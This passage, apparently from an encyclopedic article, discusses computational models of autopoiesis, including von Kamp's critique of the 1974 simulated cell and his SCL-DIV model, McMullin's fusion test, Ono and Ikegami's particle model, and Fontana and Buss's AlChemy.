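The 1973 book contains only a narrower exception, which lets one take for granted certain elements that components need in order to be what they are. Von Kamp's example is the ions in a living cell, which the cell cannot make but which proteins need in order to fold. Such elements can be part of a component without being components themselves. He suspects that the authors added the broader exception in 1974 to accommodate the catalyst. He has no direct evidence, but it is hard to see what else in the article needed it.

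Von Kamp considers a case where an exception to the definition might be tolerable. Mitochondria, the compartments that supply a cell with much of its usable energy, import most of their enzymes but make some themselves. One could perhaps call them partly autopoietic, although they don't make their own membrane lipids either. In the 1974 cell, however, the production of links depends entirely on the catalyst, the one component that comes from outside. Joining links into chains might count as a second kind of production, but the catalyst doesn't need the chains to make more links.

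Another option is to exclude the catalyst from the unit and treat the membrane alone as the autopoietic system. The membrane lets substrate through, which could count as its contribution to making new links. Von Kamp rejects this because the catalyst determines which side of the membrane is the inside, and because it would be strange to call the membrane self-producing while excluding what produces it. He proposes making the key stricter by requiring that, if all the raw materials come from outside, one of the unit's own components take part in the production step itself.

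This rule also matters for real chemistry. Luisi and his colleagues planned liposomes made of lecithin, a common membrane fat, that would carry the four enzymes needed to make more of it, which is close to the experiment the 1974 article recommended. Von Kamp says such a liposome would not be autopoietic, for the same reason as the simulated cell, because the chemist supplies the enzymes and they work in the water inside without help from the membrane. But he accepts as autopoietic one of the Zürich micelles, even though it too contains an enzyme it cannot make. Its reaction runs at the micelle's surface, where the molecules already in place hold the raw material in position. So von Kamp doesn't require a system to make every part it uses, as long as something it has made helps to make the next part.

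### Two cells side by side

McMullin (2000) had already raised a different doubt. *Some remarks on autocatalysis and autopoiesis* compares autopoiesis with collective autocatalysis, in which each chemical in a set has its production sped up by a member of the set, possibly itself. McMullin suggested that autopoiesis is roughly collective autocatalysis plus "spatial individuation". On this view, the network must also produce whatever holds it together, and this should keep it separate from other networks with the same organization.

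McMullin proposed an informal test: prepare two such networks separately, bring them into contact, and see whether there are still two. Neighbouring cells in SCL would tend to merge, if they lasted long enough to meet. He concluded that none of the model systems he reviewed was properly autopoietic, not even SCL, which he had built as an example of autopoiesis. He could not tell whether this was because the others had been designed for different purposes or because autopoiesis is harder to achieve than collective autocatalysis.

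Von Kamp answered that egg and sperm fuse in sexual reproduction, and that in some single-celled green algae the two fusing cells are indistinguishable. Nobody doubts that they were separate living cells before they fused. So although two units pass the test by staying apart, merging does not clearly mean they have failed it. McMullin had offered the test only as a rule of thumb. In SCL, merging looks like another consequence of membranes breaking, since a loose end can bond to any links it meets. Once von Kamp had stopped the membranes from breaking, he found practically no danger of fusion between cells that were not growing.

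### Cells that make their own catalysts

His program SCL-DIV changed both of the things he had objected to. Catalysts reproduce by converting two links into another catalyst:

K + 2L → 2K

Membrane links no longer decay at random. Each carries a store of "lifetime units" that shrinks with every time step, and the link disintegrates when the store is empty. Free links collect these units from the grid and pass them to the membrane, where neighbouring links share them. The membrane in turn supplies the catalysts. The membrane and the catalysts therefore depend on each other. A membrane without a catalyst inside soon has no free links to supply it, and a catalyst disintegrates if it goes too long without touching a membrane.

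The cells also grow and divide. Free links enter the membrane, and small clusters of links inside a growing cell can fuse with the membrane and cut into it until the cell splits. After some of these divisions, both halves have a catalyst.

Von Kamp ran a single cell 200 times with catalyst production switched off. Half the cells failed before step 6,000, and none reached the 50,000-step limit. With production switched on, 98 of 150 runs in a small world reached 100,000 steps. In a world four times as large, which started with four cells, 49 of 50 runs reached 200,000 steps. Individual cells still died in these runs, but others had usually divided by then.

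Reproduction also made selection possible, as expected from the 1974 account of evolution. Von Kamp introduced cells whose catalysts made links less often, and their type displaced the normal one in only three runs. When he gave the cells labels that had no effect on their behaviour, the new label won 12 of the 26 runs that reached a result, about what chance would give. Cells that made links more often therefore had an advantage, although von Kamp had chosen the difference himself and nothing new could evolve.

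Von Kamp considered the SCL-DIV cells autopoietic, apart from those in the first 200 runs, where nothing made the catalyst. His objection to broken membranes is also more natural here than it was for the 1974 cell. In one run the world had no closed membrane for more than 3,000 steps, until an open chain that still held catalysts gave rise to new cells, and few people would insist that the old cell had existed throughout.

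But SCL-DIV meets the objection by preventing breaks, so it doesn't show that a cell can mend itself. SCL-DIV also came close to producing the undying ring that Varela, Maturana and Uribe would have had to reject. One cell became too tightly packed to grow or divide, and stayed the same for 120,000 steps until von Kamp stopped the run. Its links still received lifetime units, but no new link could enter the membrane. Lifetime units also have no counterpart in chemistry, and von Kamp admitted that one could follow the theory of autopoiesis faithfully and end up with a "completely contrived" world.

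Naoaki Ono and Takashi Ikegami published a less contrived model in 1999. As von Kamp describes it, each grid position can hold many particles, and the chance that a particle moves or reacts depends on energy. One kind of particle turns raw material into more of itself and into membrane particles. Used particles turn into waste. Repulsion between particles gathers the membrane particles into thin films, so membranes appear without bonds or an instruction to close a ring. Raw material enters the resulting cells and waste leaves them. The cells grow and divide as long as the experimenter keeps replacing waste with fresh material.

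Von Kamp called these cells clearly autopoietic. They produce their own catalyst, and the repulsion between particles keeps the boundary in place. Since many particles occupy each position, losing one need not open a hole, whereas in the 1974 model every lost membrane link opened one. The 1974 model's problem with broken membranes therefore came at least partly from building the membrane out of a single row of links. That model also had no process that produced catalysts, which was a gap in the production network itself.

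### Autopoietic, but not alive

Maturana and Varela would not have called the simulated cell alive, even if it had passed every test. In their 1973 book, they reserved life for autopoiesis in physical space, which they defined through properties such as mass, force, acceleration and distance. Von Kamp notes that only distance applies to particles in SCL. He argues that adding simulated masses and forces would not help, because the particles exist as particles only for someone who interprets the program that way. The computer consumes real energy but uses none of it to make or maintain its own parts.

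This is in tension with the 1974 article's case for replacing molecules with symbols on a grid. If organization is what makes a cell alive, it is not obvious why the same organization on a grid would not be alive too. Proponents of strong artificial life, the view that a computer could literally contain life, can fairly ask what physical space adds.

In his 1993 keynote to the Second European Conference on Artificial Life, Varela argued that there could be no disembodied theory of life, and that simulations could help in understanding life but could not reconstitute it. He also predicted that any approach defining life by function alone would fail.

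The restriction to physical space excludes the simulated cell but admits Luisi's micelles, soapy droplets that few biologists would describe as living. Luisi argued in 1993 that they were alive. Von Kamp compares a tube of micelles with a tube of bacteria. The micelles are chemically stable and would last indefinitely, whereas the bacteria have to keep using energy or fall apart.

### Earlier than artificial life

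The 1974 article appeared 13 years before Christopher Langton's 1987 workshop at Los Alamos, which brought artificial life together as a field. Most work on life in simulated grids had been about copying. According to *The past, present, and future of artificial life*, von Neumann's self-replicating system led to simpler designs by Codd and Banks, and then to Langton's self-replicating loops in 1984. None of these machines had to repair itself, because nothing on their grids decayed at random. Varela, Maturana and Uribe added such decay to the same kind of grid, which made it possible to study survival there.

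Varela himself said in the keynote that his group had used cellular automata a decade before they became popular for studying emergent properties, and for a different purpose from that of the later models. The timing is right if one counts from the work of Langton and Stephen Wolfram in the early 1980s. But John Conway's Game of Life, in which simple patterns grow, move and die out on a grid, had attracted a large following since 1970.

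Other researchers were slow to build on the model. In The Observer in March 1993, McMullin described his plans to reprogram it and called the modelling of autopoiesis a "relatively unfashionable area". In his review *30 Years of Computational Autopoiesis*, McMullin (2004) called it a core thread in the history of artificial life, with a direct link back to von Neumann. He had worked on the model for over a decade by then, so he was not a neutral judge, but others had also taken an interest. The same issue of *Artificial Life* carried articles on autopoiesis by several other researchers.

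One of them was Beer, who wrote in *Autopoiesis and cognition in the game of life* (2004) that autopoiesis could transform the foundations of biology and the cognitive sciences, but that researchers first needed to build and analyse models of it. He chose a glider from the Game of Life, a pattern of five occupied squares that moves across the grid by repeatedly re-forming itself, rather than the 1974 particles. Beer used Conway's game to study Varela's question, although Varela had cited the game as an automaton concerned with something other than a unit that sets itself apart.

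Others also took up the theory more readily than the program. Etxeberria (2004), in *Autopoiesis and Natural Drift*, credits work on autopoiesis with inspiring other approaches to autonomy in biology. Hayles, a literary scholar who has written a history of cybernetics, describes Varela as a bridge between cybernetics and artificial life, and notes that he co-edited the papers of the first European conference on artificial life. She also writes that researchers in the field wanted systems that went beyond circular self-organization and produced something new. A simulated cell that only stayed the same was therefore less useful to them than a program that copied itself and evolved.

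Von Kamp's comparison gives another reason to doubt that the program had much direct influence. He found autopoietic units in several other artificial chemistries, including Ono and Ikegami's, and wrote that autopoiesis had not directly motivated any of them. Their builders were mostly interested in how the first cells could have formed. If he is right, people could arrive at self-producing cells without starting from the 1974 model.

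In a 2003 review, Luisi denied that autopoiesis was a concept of artificial life and presented it as a description of life based on actual cells. His view fits the origin of the idea and his own laboratory work with it. But it is too narrow as history, because Maturana and Varela had a simulation in draft before their book appeared, and Varela later helped organize artificial life research in Europe.

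### Does the boundary have to be in space?

The arguments about broken membranes depend on the assumption that an autopoietic unit needs a boundary with a location on the grid. Walter Fontana and Leo Buss questioned this in the 1990s with AlChemy, a simulated chemistry with no space in it. Its "molecules" are short mathematical expressions that react by operating on one another, and some collections of them keep regenerating their own members. Whether an expression belongs to such a collection depends on its form and how it reacts, not on its location. Fontana and Buss argued that Maturana and Varela needed a membrane only because they had no theory of the components themselves.

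Von Kamp thought AlChemy gave a much clearer account of organization than Maturana and Varela had, and he recommended it to artificial life researchers as a better starting point. But he still thought a membrane was necessary. Two copies of the same collection in one container would be one collection, so nothing in AlChemy can be an individual in the way a bacterium is. Fontana and Buss accepted that reproduction would require a way to keep two copies apart.

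*Autocatalysis, Autopoiesis, and the Opportunity Cost of Individuality* (Kliska and Nehaniv, 2024) returns to autopoiesis without spatial boundaries, using network science and the idea of a "metabolic boundary". If such a boundary were enough, a hole in the 1974 membrane would count against calling the cell autopoietic only when it interrupted production. The catalyst would still be a problem, because it is the one part of the network that the network does not make.
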